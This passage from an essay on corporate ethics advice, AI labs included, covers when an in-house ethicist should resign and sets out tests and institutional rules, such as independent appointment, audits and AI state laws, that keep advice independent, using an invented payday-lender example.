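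Akyol presents this as a risk and makes no claim about any particular philosopher. He also classes writing a constitution with building frameworks, but whoever writes a constitution has to decide what a model should value and why, which is close to the questioning he wants to protect. According to Anthropic's January 2026 announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, the current version replaces a list of standalone principles with explanations of why Claude should act in certain ways. Anthropic employees wrote those explanations, but outsiders can read and criticise them.

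There is little public evidence of what the philosophers have changed. Sutherland thinks they hold fairly senior posts and are shaping how companies develop their models, and he points to how often Claude talks about honesty. According to a news summary reposted in *Why big AI labs are hiring more philosophers* (BenLurkin, 2026), Gabriel credits philosophical work with an industry-wide fall in hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact. He is well placed to know, but he also has an interest in the claim, and engineers were working on the same problem by other means. A company could test the claim by training one version of a model with the philosophers' contribution and another without it.

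Even if Gabriel is right, he has shown only that philosophers influence how models behave. Companies decide separately whether to build a more powerful model, when to release it and whom to sell it to, and none of these accounts describes a philosopher changing any of those decisions.

### When to stay and when to leave

Whether that kind of influence is enough depends on what the ethicist doubts. If she thinks a chatbot is acceptable but misleads people, making it more honest helps its users even if the company's motives are poor. But if she thinks nobody should build the system, the same work helps the company build it, which puts her in a worse position than George, who could at least work slowly.

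An ethicist's decision to stay is easier to defend if she sees plans before the company commits to them and can name decisions that went differently because of her. At least one of those decisions should have gone against the company's interests, since it might have made changes that suited it anyway. The harm in the rest of her work also has to be small enough, or reversible enough, for those decisions to outweigh it. The same record might therefore justify staying at a company that sells intrusive advertising but not at one that sells weapons to a government that uses them on its own people.

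She must also be able to leave and speak freely afterwards. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former philosophy doctoral student, left OpenAI in 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would act responsibly. The company's exit papers included a promise not to criticise it. He refused to sign, expecting to lose shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth, and OpenAI dropped the demand only after journalists reported it. Few people could afford that choice, and whistleblower laws cover only some of what an ethicist might want to reveal. So she should ask about the exit terms before she joins, while the company is still trying to hire her.

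The clearest sign that she should leave is that the company uses her name to defend something she opposed. Other signs are easier to miss. She may learn about important plans only after they are settled, as OpenAI's expert council did, or find that people who used to ask her whether to do something now ask only how to word it. She may also notice that she has stopped asking questions because the answers might oblige her to act. Hoffman thought this had happened at the American Psychological Association.

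Because these changes come slowly, she could write down what would make her resign before she starts, and give the list to a friend with no connection to the company. She may later have good reasons to change it, but she will have to explain them to someone who doesn't depend on her salary. Such a friend might have helped the older chemist who offered George the job. He disliked the weapons too, but ended up recruiting for the laboratory.

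## Tests that separate honest moral reasoning from rationalisation

If an ethicist writes down what would make her resign before a company starts paying her, a friend who keeps the list can later compare it with what she says, without knowing any moral philosophy. A single argument is harder to judge, because an honest adviser and one who is rationalising, whose wish for a conclusion steers the search for reasons, may offer the same valid argument in the same words.

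An honest adviser would reconsider her verdict if her reasons proved false but not if the client wanted the opposite, while a rationaliser would do the reverse. Nobody can directly observe what an adviser would have done in these cases, but there are ways to approximate it.

### A lender's question

Suppose a lender wants to advertise to people whom banks have refused, and asks an ethicist whether it may. It lends $400 for a month for a fee of $80, a rate of about 240% a year. A borrower who can't repay may pay another $80 to extend the loan by a month, up to five times. The lender offers this argument:

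1. Adults are entitled to make their own decisions about money.
2. People who take these loans have decided that they want them.
3. Keeping the loans from them would put someone else's judgement in place of theirs.
4. So the lender may advertise to them.

The argument resembles the one for letting homeless people join Lilly's drug trials, and it is just as respectable. In this invented example, the lender's accounts for its last 1,000 borrowers show that it spent $100 finding and serving each one.

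| Borrowers | What they did | Fees each paid | Lender's profit or loss on the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 550 | Repaid after one month | $80 | −$11,000 |
| 300 | Extended five times, then repaid | $480 | +$114,000 |
| 150 | Paid three fees and never repaid the $400 | $240 | −$39,000 |

The lender makes $64,000 in all. If everyone had repaid after a month, it would have lost $20,000. On their application forms, 900 of the 1,000 borrowers had said they expected to repay within the month.

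### Publicity

In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Kant proposed that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if the policy behind it (its "maxim") is incompatible with being made public. To apply this test, an adviser writes down the client's policy and its purpose, imagines the people affected reading it, and asks whether the plan would still work. One of Kant's examples is a large state that wants to annex a small neighbour whose land divides its territory. It can't announce this policy, because small states would unite against it.

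The lender could advertise "We lend to people the banks turn away", but not "We want customers who wrongly expect to repay in a month, because we lose money on those who do". Both sentences describe the same plan, so the lender can pass the test by choosing the first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) treats the right level of precision as an unsolved problem. The more precisely someone states a maxim, the likelier it is that publishing it would defeat its purpose. Too much precision would rule out even innocent plans, such as a police raid on the mafia, which would fail if the police announced the date.

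An adviser can limit the client's freedom in wording the maxim by removing one feature of the plan at a time and asking whether the client would still go ahead. The lender would go ahead if its posters were a different colour, but not if borrowers couldn't extend their loans, so the maxim should mention the extensions, which the poster leaves out.

Passing Kant's publicity test proves little, and Kant himself offered it only as a way to detect injustice. A state too strong to fear its neighbours could publish its plan to annex one of them and carry it out anyway. Similarly, a lender whose customers have nowhere else to borrow could state its policy candidly and still find plenty of borrowers.

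Failing the publicity test isn't conclusive either. The utilitarian Henry Sidgwick thought that some acts may be right only if they stay secret, and a lender has good reason to hide how it spots forged payslips. The philosopher David Luban suggested that a maxim's failure under publicity counts against it only if the people who would defeat it have at least partly moral grounds for doing so. Forgers have no moral grounds for evading the lender's checks, but borrowers have good grounds for turning down a loan once they learn what it is likely to cost.

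John Rawls applied publicity to principles instead of single policies. In his theory, people choosing principles of justice must assume that everybody will know them. Brad Hooker defends a similar requirement in *Publicity in morality* (2010), that moral rules must be suitable for justifying one's behaviour to others. By that standard, the lender must be able to give a borrower in her sixth month the same reason it gave its ethicist. Telling her that she chose the loan is a poor justification when she expected to pay $80 and has paid $480.

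### Universalising the rule

Kant's universal-law test is whether the client could want everyone in its position to follow the same policy. It is related to the publicity test. Classics of Strategy's *Kant and the Birth of Modern Idealism* gives the example of a state that signs a peace treaty while secretly reserving grounds for the next war. The secrecy suggests that the state couldn't want other states to do the same.

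If every lender advertised to people whom banks had refused, someone who couldn't repay one loan would take a second to cover the fee on the first, then a third. More borrowers would default, and each default would cost a lender $400. So the lender's profit depends partly on its rivals not advertising this way, which the lender leaves out of its argument about choice.

A clever adviser can get round this by writing an exception into the rule. "A lender may advertise to these people if it reaches them first" applies to everyone, though only one lender can benefit from it. Honest advisers add conditions too, such as checking that a borrower has no other loans. One way to tell an honest condition from a self-serving one is to ask whether the client would keep it when it worked against them. This lender would have to stay out of any town that a rival had reached first.

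### Swapping places

The adviser can also imagine being each person the plan affects, with that person's income and knowledge, and ask whether she would accept the plan. An executive who pictures herself short of $400 will probably picture herself repaying the loan on payday, because she has a salary. She has imagined being one of the 550 borrowers for whom the loan worked, perhaps without noticing.

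Rawls's method of choosing rules without knowing who you will be makes rationalisation harder. The executive would then face a 30% chance of paying $480 in fees on a $400 loan and a 15% chance of defaulting. She might still accept those odds if the alternative were losing the car she drives to work. That would be a real argument for the lender, and a better one than it offered.

*Is it time for studying real-life debiasing?* cites research in which taking another party's perspective reduced mistakes in predicting other people's behaviour. The psychologists Tal Eyal, Mary Steffel and Nicholas Epley tested the idea in 25 experiments, published in 2018, and found no consistent gain in accuracy. Asking people what they thought did help. An adviser who wants to know how borrowers see the loan in its sixth month should telephone some who got that far, and she should choose them herself.

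### The reversal test

In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) wanted to detect status quo bias, an irrational preference for an option because it keeps things as they are. They cite a survey of Californian electricity customers. Among those with a reliable supply, about 60% preferred their existing reliability and price, and only 6% chose the cheaper, less reliable service. Among those with an unreliable supply, 58% preferred their existing service and 6% chose the more reliable one.

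The test is to ask someone who thinks increasing some quantity would be bad whether reducing it would also be bad. Anyone who says yes is claiming that the present level is better than any slightly higher or lower one. Few levels can have that property, so this person should explain why the present level does. Bostrom and Ord's example is a safe method of raising human intelligence. Most people who oppose it would also oppose lowering intelligence, and would have to explain why the present level is the right one.

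Suppose a legislator proposes cutting the limit on loan extensions from five to one, and the lender objects that this would take away borrowers' choice. An adviser can ask the lender whether it should allow ten. If it says yes, it is at least consistent, and the consequences of its principle are clear. If it says no, because borrowers would sink too deep into debt, it already accepts limits that protect people from their own choices, and it has to explain why five is the right one.

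Bostrom and Ord accept that there may be good reasons to keep a quantity at its current level. Evolution may have set it well, or changing it may be too expensive or too risky. A lender can use these reasons as excuses, saying that competition has settled on five loan extensions, that new software would be expensive, and that nobody knows what a stricter limit would do. Bostrom and Ord's replies also apply to the lender. Evolution favours reproduction rather than wellbeing, much as competition favours profit. A one-off expense has to be weighed against a lasting benefit, and a change with uncertain effects may turn out better than expected.

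They also propose a second test for people who appeal to the cost of change. In their example, a chemical in the water dulls everyone's mind and a treatment exactly makes up for the loss. When the chemical later disappears, the treatment will leave people cleverer than they were at the start. Hardly anyone would poison the water again to prevent this, so the gain must be worth having. Applied to the lender, the test is whether anyone would restore the four extensions after the first for the borrowers' sake if a software fault had blocked them for a year and staff and customers had got used to it. If nobody would, concern for borrowers was never the reason for keeping them.

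The test can also be a problem for the lender's critics. Someone who thinks more of this advertising would be harmful, but wouldn't want existing lenders to disappear, must explain why the present amount of credit is about right. Clarke (2016) argues that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than Bostrom and Ord thought and that they missed one way of meeting the burden of proof. The test was also designed to detect bias towards the status quo, whereas this lender's main temptation is the money it would earn from a change.

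### Considering the opposite

An adviser can pass each of these tests by rewording the argument. Other tests change how she reaches her verdict, and psychologists have tried several in experiments.

In 1979 Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave 48 students two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it doesn't. Supporters of the death penalty thought the first study was better conducted, and opponents preferred the second. The same thing happens on other subjects. In *I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, people who believed that violent video games are harmful rated the quality of a study that supported their view 4.7 on average, and one that contradicted it 3.2. Sceptics rated the same two studies 3.4 and 4.2. The 1979 experiment also found that mixed evidence drives the two sides further apart, but later experiments that measured opinions directly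 did not confirm this.

Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, tested ways to reduce bias in two experiments with 150 participants. Getting people to consider the opposite, for instance by asking whether they would have thought as well of a study if it had reached the other conclusion, helped more than telling them to be as fair and unbiased as possible. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer later found that experts who listed arguments against a suggested figure were less influenced by it. According to a review by Axt and To (2024), *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?*, the method has also reduced overconfidence and hindsight bias. One study they describe suggests that it works only when people find the alternative believable.

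Some newer results are weaker. In *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection*, people who had seen a supplier's high past score put their chance of using it again at 74%, compared with 68% if they had also considered the opposite. Considering the opposite hardly changed their ratings of its service.

In *What happened and what proves you wrong?*, Lenz, Zohrevand and colleagues (2026) gave 293 German police officers and trainees the facts of a real Dutch murder case that had ended in a wrongful conviction. After naming a suspect or sketching what might have happened, the participants received new evidence that made the convicted man's guilt very unlikely. Some had to list how this evidence supported their first answer, and others how it contradicted that answer. The two groups rated his guilt about the same, but the second group proposed more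 next steps that could prove them wrong. Participants may have had little bias to remove, because people in a pilot study had not thought him clearly more likely to be guilty than an unknown person.

Suppose the lender sends its ethicist a survey in which 92% of customers say they are satisfied. She asks whether she would trust the survey if 92% had regretted the loan. She would then look for a flaw, and might find that the lender had questioned only people who repaid within a month. A rationaliser can do the same exercise with an opposite result too silly to take seriously, such as every customer hating the company.

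### Committing in advance

In one hiring experiment, evaluators tended to treat whichever qualifications the male candidate had as the important ones. Axt and To report that the bias against women disappeared when evaluators had to commit to criteria before seeing the candidates. Without that commitment, evaluators had been adjusting the weight they gave each qualification to fit the answer they preferred.

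Scientists use a stricter version of this test when they submit registered reports, which journals accept based on the study's plan, before anyone has collected the data. After that, researchers can make only minor changes, and *Practical routes to preregistration* notes that they need the editors' approval for those. *Implementing open science and reproducible research practices in mental health research* cites a comparison in which 56% of registered reports failed to support their main hypothesis, against 4% of ordinary studies. Part of the gap may exist because researchers choose this format for riskier ideas, but it is hard to believe that honest predictions would succeed 96% of the time.

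Before she opens the lender's accounts, the ethicist could write down that she will advise against the plan if more than one in ten borrowers pay more in fees than they borrowed. If the accounts show that three in ten do, she must either advise against the plan or explain to whoever holds her written statement why the limit was wrong. She may have a good explanation, for example that most of those borrowers kept a job because of the loan. An adviser who wants to approve the plan can cheat by finding out roughly what the figures are before setting the limit, or by setting a limit that no lender would ever exceed.

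### Hiding the client's interest

In an experiment published in 2013, Daniel Murrie, Marcus Boccaccini and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess the same offenders' files, telling some that they were working for the prosecution and others that they were working for the defence. Those who believed the prosecution had hired them tended to score the offenders as more dangerous, even though they used standard scoring systems, a constraint that ethicists lack.

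Scientists often hide information from themselves for this reason. Particle physicists may add a secret number to their data and remove it only after settling every choice in the analysis, so that nobody can stop looking for errors because the answer looks right. In medicine, Asbjørn Hróbjartsson and colleagues collected 21 trials in which some assessors knew which patients had received the treatment and others did not. On average, those who knew exaggerated the odds ratio, a measure of the treatment's effect, by 36%.

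A colleague could disguise the lender's case as that of a shop that rents furniture to people with bad credit and makes its profit from those who pay late. If the ethicist condemns the shop and approves the lender, she has to name a difference between them that matters. But if the lender writes the disguised file, it can include the argument about choice and omit the accounts, so even an impartial ethicist would be judging from a slanted description. An in-house ethicist can also usually guess whose plan she is reading.

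### Assigning an opponent

After the wrongful conviction that Lenz and colleagues used, the Dutch police began asking an investigator from outside the team to challenge its theory in difficult cases. There is some evidence that this encourages critical thinking, but the effects are subtle and depend on how open the team's leader is to criticism. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth found that people who sincerely disagree provoke more original thinking in a group than people playing devil's advocate. George Ball's dissent was sincere, but his colleagues treated him as a devil's advocate.

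In an adversarial collaboration, sincere opponents design a study together. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had reported in 2010 that day-to-day happiness stops rising with income at about $75,000 a year, and Matthew Killingsworth had reported in 2021 that it keeps rising. With Barbara Mellers as referee, they reanalysed Killingsworth's data and agreed in 2023 that happiness levels off only among the unhappiest fifth or so. Such collaborations don't always end in agreement. Supporters of two rival theories of consciousness agreed on predictions in advance and tested them on 256 people. The results, published in 2025, challenged both theories, but neither camp abandoned its own. *Next steps after airing disagreement on a scientific issue with policy implications* recommends that opponents in a dispute about a virus in salmon repeat the experiment together under a plan they have registered.

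An opponent with access to the lender's accounts would soon notice that the lender loses money on everyone who repays promptly. With only the four-step argument, the opponent could do little more than object that choice isn't everything, and the lender could reply that it had never said so. A company can therefore win easily, even against a brilliant opponent, by withholding the figures.

### The record of verdicts

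A series of verdicts is better evidence of whether an adviser judges honestly than a single approval, which shows almost nothing because honest advisers approve many plans too. The table shows how likely it is that an adviser approves everything, given an unbroken run of approvals. It assumes an outsider who at first thinks the adviser is equally likely to approve everything or to judge each plan honestly.

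| Approvals in a row | If an honest adviser would approve 70% of these plans | If an honest adviser would approve 95% of them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 51% |
| 5 | 86% | 56% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 74% |

One objection to judging advisers by their refusals is that perhaps only well-run companies ask for ethical advice, in which case an honest adviser may agree with her clients every time. If 95% of her clients' plans are acceptable, she would approve 20 in a row more than a third of the time. A fair record also has to include the plans that clients changed or dropped on her advice.

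The objection weakens the evidence from a run of approvals but doesn't remove it. Outsiders also can't assume that only well-run companies seek ethical advice, since the corporate boards Brian studied all grew out of actual or expected public controversies. Refusals can mislead too, because a company could submit a plan it never meant to carry out so that its ethicist has something to refuse.

A more revealing test is whether the adviser keeps to the same principles when they stop favouring the client. Suppose the ethicist approves the lender's advertising out of respect for borrowers' choices. A year later, some borrowers ask for the right to block themselves from extending a loan more than once, and she advises the lender to refuse because people in difficulty can't foresee what they will need. Each argument might be persuasive on its own, but together her two recommendations fit the lender's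 profits better than they fit any view about choice.

Outsiders can test an ethics adviser by taking the reason she gave for an approval and asking her to apply it to a case where it would cost the client money. An honest adviser will follow her reason or name a difference between the cases that she would also accept if a rival company relied on it. The test doesn't depend on how often she refuses clients, so it also works for an adviser whose clients are all well run. It requires both her verdicts and her reasons, and companies seldom publish either.

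Some advisers will pass such tests even though their advice always suits the client. A sincere libertarian may think that adults should be free to take any loan, rent any sofa and block themselves from any extension, and would say so whoever was paying. If the lender hired her for those views, the bias lies in its choice of adviser, not in her reasoning.

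## Rules and institutions that keep ethics advice independent

Testing an ethics adviser's reasoning cannot show whether a company hired her for her opinions, but a rule about who chooses her can prevent this. Rules can also cover who may dismiss her, who pays her, what information she may see and what happens to her advice. Each rule makes it harder for a company to get convenient advice in one way, and each has a drawback.

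### Who appoints and dismisses

A company that can dismiss its advisers at will can shop for opinions slowly, without ever asking a second panel. Suppose 30% of qualified ethicists would honestly approve the kind of plan a company favours. It picks a board at random, and each year it replaces everyone who voted no with new people picked the same way. After n years the expected share of members who approve is

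1 − 0.7ⁿ⁺¹

The share starts at 30% and rises to 51% after one year, 66% after two and 76% after three, even though no board member has changed her mind or taken a bribe.

An organisation can make its ethics board more independent by letting an outside body, such as a university or a professional society, appoint the members, and by allowing dismissal only for stated faults such as leaking documents. But an outside body may appoint people who don't understand the business, and a lazy adviser with this protection is hard to remove. Meta, which owns Facebook, tried a compromise with its Oversight Board. Since 2020 the board has ruled on whether the company was right to remove or keep particular posts. Meta chose the first chairs and then picked the other early members with them. Only the trustees of a separate trust can remove a member, and they aren't allowed to remove anyone for how they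 voted.

### Reporting to the directors

An in-house ethicist usually answers to the managers whose conduct she is supposed to question. For *An Investigation of Ethics Officer Independence*, Hoffman, Neill and Stovall (2008) interviewed ten current and retired ethics officers about this conflict. They concluded that the board of directors, which can dismiss the chief executive, should hire ethics officers, receive their reports and be the only body that can fire them. Ten interviews can't show that this would reduce misconduct, and ethics officers stand to gain from greater independence. The proposal rests mainly on the argument that people can't reliably police someone who controls their career.

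American lawmakers accepted that argument for auditors after Enron collapsed. Since 2002, a committee of independent directors, not the managers, has had to hire, pay and oversee a listed company's auditor. Companies can mostly decide for themselves who does this for their ethics officers. SCCE, a professional society for compliance staff, quotes a 2007 white paper that called the reporting line "perhaps the single biggest influence" on an officer's credibility and authority.

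Reporting to the directors has drawbacks, which Hoffman and colleagues asked their interviewees about. Managers may stop confiding in an ethics officer who can go over their heads, so she may hear of fewer problems early enough to solve them quietly. Directors meet only a few times a year and may already have approved the strategy she objects to.

Companies may also not listen to their ethics officers. The French cement maker Lafarge was one of the first companies to have one, yet in 2022 it pleaded guilty in the United States over payments to terrorist groups in Syria and paid $778 million. The business ethicist Geert Demuijnck thinks the officer plainly lacked power, according to EDHEC Vox's *Business ethics* (2026). He interviewed 24 ethics and compliance officers at France's largest listed companies, and recommends that the chief executive not control their pay and that particular directors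 be in charge of ethics. He also favours a committee of outsiders, partly because executives can protect themselves by pointing to its advice. That protection helps an executive who wants to refuse a profitable deal, but it would equally help one who wants to accept it.

### Who pays, and for how long

The best evidence about how payment affects independence comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Many factories there must have a private auditor test their emissions, and they used to choose and pay the auditor themselves. "Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors" (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, describes a two-year experiment with 473 plants there. About half the plants kept the old system. The others got a randomly assigned auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central pool and knew that other technicians would repeat some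 of the measurements. In the second year these auditors also earned more for accuracy.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but independent measurements put the figure at 59%. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants they audited then cut pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, a modest amount. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the change in payment. The repeat measurements may have mattered most, and nobody can repeat an ethicist's judgement in that way. But the old system shows how badly a compulsory review can work when the company under review hires the reviewer.

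An ethics board could have a similar pool, paid for by a levy on the whole industry, but whoever ran the pool would have considerable influence over the advisers. Meta instead funds its Oversight Board through a trust, to which it gave $130 million that it can't take back. This protects members from a sudden funding cut, but as the money runs down they depend on Meta to add more, as it did in 2022.

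A fixed term also protects an adviser, especially if it can't be renewed, because she has no next contract to worry about. It also makes her less likely to grow too close to the company. In "Monitoring Global Supply Chains" (2016), Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill examined nearly 17,000 inspections of factories that supply global brands. Inspectors recorded fewer violations when they had been to the factory before, and when the factory rather than the brand paid for the inspection. The drawback of a fixed term is that an adviser has to leave just as she has learned how the company works. American law partly solves this problem in accountancy by making the partner in charge of an audit step down after five years but letting the firm carry on. Near the end of her term an ethicist may also hope for a job at the company, so a fixed term works better with a ban on taking one for a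 year or two afterwards.

### What advisers may see, stop and publish

An adviser who sees only what managers choose to show her can be honest but useless, as the lender's opponent would have been without the accounts. A right to open any file and question any employee prevents this, but it also raises the risk of leaks. Staff who know that an ethicist may read their reports may also leave out the awkward parts, as General Motors taught its employees to do.

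A veto is the strongest power an adviser can have, and research ethics committees show that organisations can work under one. It prevents what happened at Axon, where the chief executive announced the drones that the ethics board had voted against. But people with a veto tend to be blamed for the harm they allow and seldom for the good they prevent, so they may refuse too much. A company also has a strong reason to influence who holds the veto, and it may delay asking for approval until a refusal would be ruinous.

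A milder rule lets the company reject advice but makes it explain why in public. Meta's Oversight Board can issue binding rulings on particular posts, and Meta must respond publicly within 60 days to its non-binding policy recommendations. The duty to answer is easy to meet when the company has a good reason and embarrassing when it has none. But companies can give empty answers. British listed companies have had to follow a governance code or explain why not since the 1990s, and researchers have found that many of the explanations are standard phrases. The duty also covers only questions that reach the adviser. In January 2025 Meta loosened its rules on hateful speech, and the Oversight Board later complained that the company had acted hastily and outside its usual procedure.

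Publishing the advice lets outsiders check whether an adviser keeps to her principles when they stop favouring the client, and see when a company has quoted her selectively. It may also make managers reluctant to ask about anything embarrassing, and advisers may write more cautiously if they know journalists will read their opinions. One way to reduce both problems is to publish the question and the verdict at once and the full reasoning after the product has been launched or dropped. If the verdict were not published early, a company could hide refusals, and its public record would again consist of approvals.

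### What prosecutors ask

US federal prosecutors already consider many of these choices when they judge a company's compliance programme. According to the Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (September 2024), they should ask whether the programme is well designed, has enough resources and power to function, and works in practice. Mondaq's *Despite Reduced Enforcement, Strong Compliance Programs Remain Essential* confirms that this text still guides them in 2026.

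Prosecutors' detailed questions about the power of compliance staff resemble those Biddle and colleagues wanted outsiders to ask ethics offices. Prosecutors may ask whether compliance staff report directly to the directors, and whether senior managers are present when they do. They may compare the staff's rank and pay with those of other departments, and check whether the staff can get the data they need. They may also ask whether the company has ever refused the staff resources, and why, and whether it has stopped or changed any deal because of their concerns.

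The Department of Justice describes its questions as neither a checklist nor a formula, so companies can't treat them as boxes to tick. A single crime doesn't prove that a programme failed, since no programme prevents every crime.

The questions are a limited check on ethics advice because prosecutors ask them only when they are already investigating a possible crime, and the answers usually stay private. Like most compliance officers' work, the questions also concern only obedience to the law. Prosecutors might find a gap like the one between research and sales at Lilly, but they would have no reason to ask whether recruiting homeless volunteers was fair.

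How much a company gains from a good programme depends on enforcement. On 10 March 2026 the Department of Justice issued its first department-wide policy on corporate crime, which excludes antitrust cases. Under the policy, as summarised in Kelley Drye's *DOJ Releases First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026), prosecutors should decline to charge a company that reports its own misconduct, cooperates fully and fixes the problem, unless there are aggravating circumstances such as a previous offence. The company must still give up the proceeds and compensate victims. A company that narrowly misses these conditions should in most cases get a fine 50% to 75% lower and no outside monitor.

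This policy rewards companies for finding misconduct early, which gives them a reason to let their compliance staff look for it. Paul, Weiss' *DOJ Releases First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* notes that companies must still trace the causes of misconduct and run an effective programme. But a company that is spared a monitor loses one of the few independent people who could check whether its programme had improved. The reward also matters less if companies don't expect to be prosecuted, and Mondaq describes enforcement as reduced.

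The department has kept adding to its rules. In October, MLex's *New US DOJ Fraud Division gets marching orders for corporate investigations* reported that a new Fraud Division would follow the same policies. On 3 December the Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance on judging compliance programmes at companies that develop, deploy or use "super intelligence", its term for advanced AI, according to Compliance Week's *DOJ guidance sets the bar for what prosecutors expect* (2026).

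### Codes of ethics in court

Investors have had little success in suing companies that praised their own ethics. In 2010 Mark Hurd, the chief executive of the computer maker Hewlett-Packard, resigned after the company said that he had broken its standards of conduct, which it had publicised after a spying scandal four years earlier. In *Retail Wholesale Union v. Hewlett-Packard Co* (2017), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected the shareholders' fraud claim. It held that a code of conduct is inherently aspirational, meaning that it describes how people should behave without promising that they always do.

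Two years later another appeals court took the same view of the health insurer Cigna. In December 2014 Cigna published a pamphlet in which executives said integrity and obeying the law were important. Between April 2014 and December 2015 regulators sent the company more than 75 notices about breaches of the rules for Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people, and in January 2016 they stopped it from enrolling new Medicare customers. Its shares fell by about 3% in four days. In *Singh v. Cigna Corp*, Judge Cabranes (2019) called the pamphlet's statements "a textbook example of 'puffery'", which in law means praise too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on.

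The court contrasted Cigna with JinkoSolar, a Chinese solar company that had told investors it had pollution-control equipment and environmental teams on duty 24 hours a day. The court had let investors sue over those statements in an earlier case because they were specific.

The distinction makes sense in securities law. If every breach of a code counted as fraud, shareholders could turn almost any misconduct into a lawsuit, and cautious companies would stop publishing codes. But the distinction also gives companies another reason to keep their promises vague. A company can be sued for describing specific safeguards that don't exist, while a promise to "act with integrity" brings goodwill with little legal risk.

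The lawyers Lightdale, Shapiro and Nguyen found that some courts still let suits over codes go ahead after the Cigna ruling. Signet, a jewellery company accused of tolerating sexual harassment, had a code that promised a workplace free of it. A&O Shearman's *Southern District Of New York Denies Motion For Judgment On The Pleadings* describes how the company cited the Cigna case but failed to end the suit. Signet later settled for $240 million. A general promise can evidently matter in court when a company makes it in answer to a particular accusation.

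### Outside checks on AI companies

Recent state laws on AI make some promises more expensive to break. California's SB 53 requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The law allows fines of up to $1 million per violation if a developer doesn't follow its own framework or makes a materially false statement about following it, though honest and reasonable mistakes are exempt. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) has similar rules, with fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations. Both laws fix the problem that the Cigna ruling left, because the promise is enforceable whether or not an investor relied on it. The fines are small, however, since $1 million is at most 0.2% of the revenue of any company large enough for the Illinois rule to apply.

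Illinois also requires an annual audit by an independent third party, starting in 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that most of the law follows California's and New York's laws, but neither of those states requires an audit. The table compares the Illinois audit with the choices above.

| Design choice | What the Act requires | What it leaves to the developer |
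|---|---|---|
| Appointment | An auditor with proven competence | Choosing the auditor, and replacing it |
| Payment | No financial interest on either side, and no fee that depends on the result | Paying the auditor |
| Information | Access to all material reasonably necessary, without redactions | Banning notes and copies, and insisting on inspection at its own premises |
| Power | A report on material departures from the rules, with recommendations | Whether to accept the recommendations |
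| Publication | A summary and a redacted report within 30 days | Making the redactions, which it must describe and justify |
| Term | An audit every year | How many years the same auditor stays |

The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have enough power, which is close to what prosecutors ask. But the audit covers only whether the developer meets the Act's requirements, and the most important of these is a framework that the developer writes itself. The Act is also limited to catastrophes, defined as single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, so it would not have covered OpenAI's plan for erotic chats.

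Employees see what a company does between its yearly audits. SB 53 forbids developers to punish certain employees for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, or to make them sign contracts that would prevent such reports. Large developers must provide an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and show the reports to their directors every quarter, except any director accused in a report. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to her dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Illinois copied the channel and the ban on retaliation.

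These rules cover only staff responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents, so a philosopher who works on a chatbot's manners may not qualify. They protect reports to officials and to certain people inside the company, but not to journalists. They do not protect an ethicist whose concern is that a product is degrading rather than catastrophically dangerous.

Rewarding whistleblowers may work better than protecting them. In "Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?" (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. In health care, where an employee can often sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in industries without that option. Health care differs from other industries in many ways, so the reward may not explain the whole gap. SB 53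 offers no such reward. *Whistleblower program coming to DOJ's fraud division, McDonald says in memo* (Appel, 2026) reports that federal prosecutors are planning a programme to encourage tips about business fraud.

### Whether programmes reduce misconduct

Having an ethics programme predicts very little about a company's conduct. Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests and staff at the bank Wells Fargo opened accounts that customers hadn't asked for, although both companies had ethics and compliance officers, as the University of Kansas' *Ethics and compliance officers face challenges to their legitimacy, study finds* (2017) points out. Two cases don't show how the average company behaves, but larger studies are also discouraging.

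In 2008 Muel Kaptein and Mark Schwartz reviewed 79 studies of company codes. About 35% found that codes worked, 16% found a weak effect, 33% found no significant effect and 14% had mixed results. Many of the studies relied on asking people what they would do or what they had seen. The studies also measured such different things that their figures can't be combined into one estimate. In 2002 Marie McKendall and two colleagues used official records instead, comparing the ethics programmes of about a hundred large American companies with their violations of workplace safety law. Companies with more elaborate programmes did not have fewer violations.

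Enforcing an ethics code seems to matter more than having one. In "Bad Apples, Bad Cases, and Bad Barrels" (2010), Jennifer Kish-Gephart, David Harrison and Linda Treviño pooled 136 studies of unethical choices at work. Once they allowed for other influences, having a code made no detectable difference, but people who thought their company enforced its code made fewer unethical choices. Kaptein later surveyed about 5,000 American workers and found less reported misconduct where ethics programmes had more parts, such as training, a hotline and monitoring. Neither result establishes cause, because honest managers may both enforce codes and behave well, and employees who like their employer may rate it well on everything.

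Hotlines are easier to study because they leave records. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch examined the internal reporting systems of more than a thousand American companies in 2020. Companies whose employees used these systems more later faced fewer and smaller lawsuits and government fines. A company might therefore worry more about a rarely used hotline than a busy one, though again a healthy culture could explain both the reports and the fewer lawsuits.

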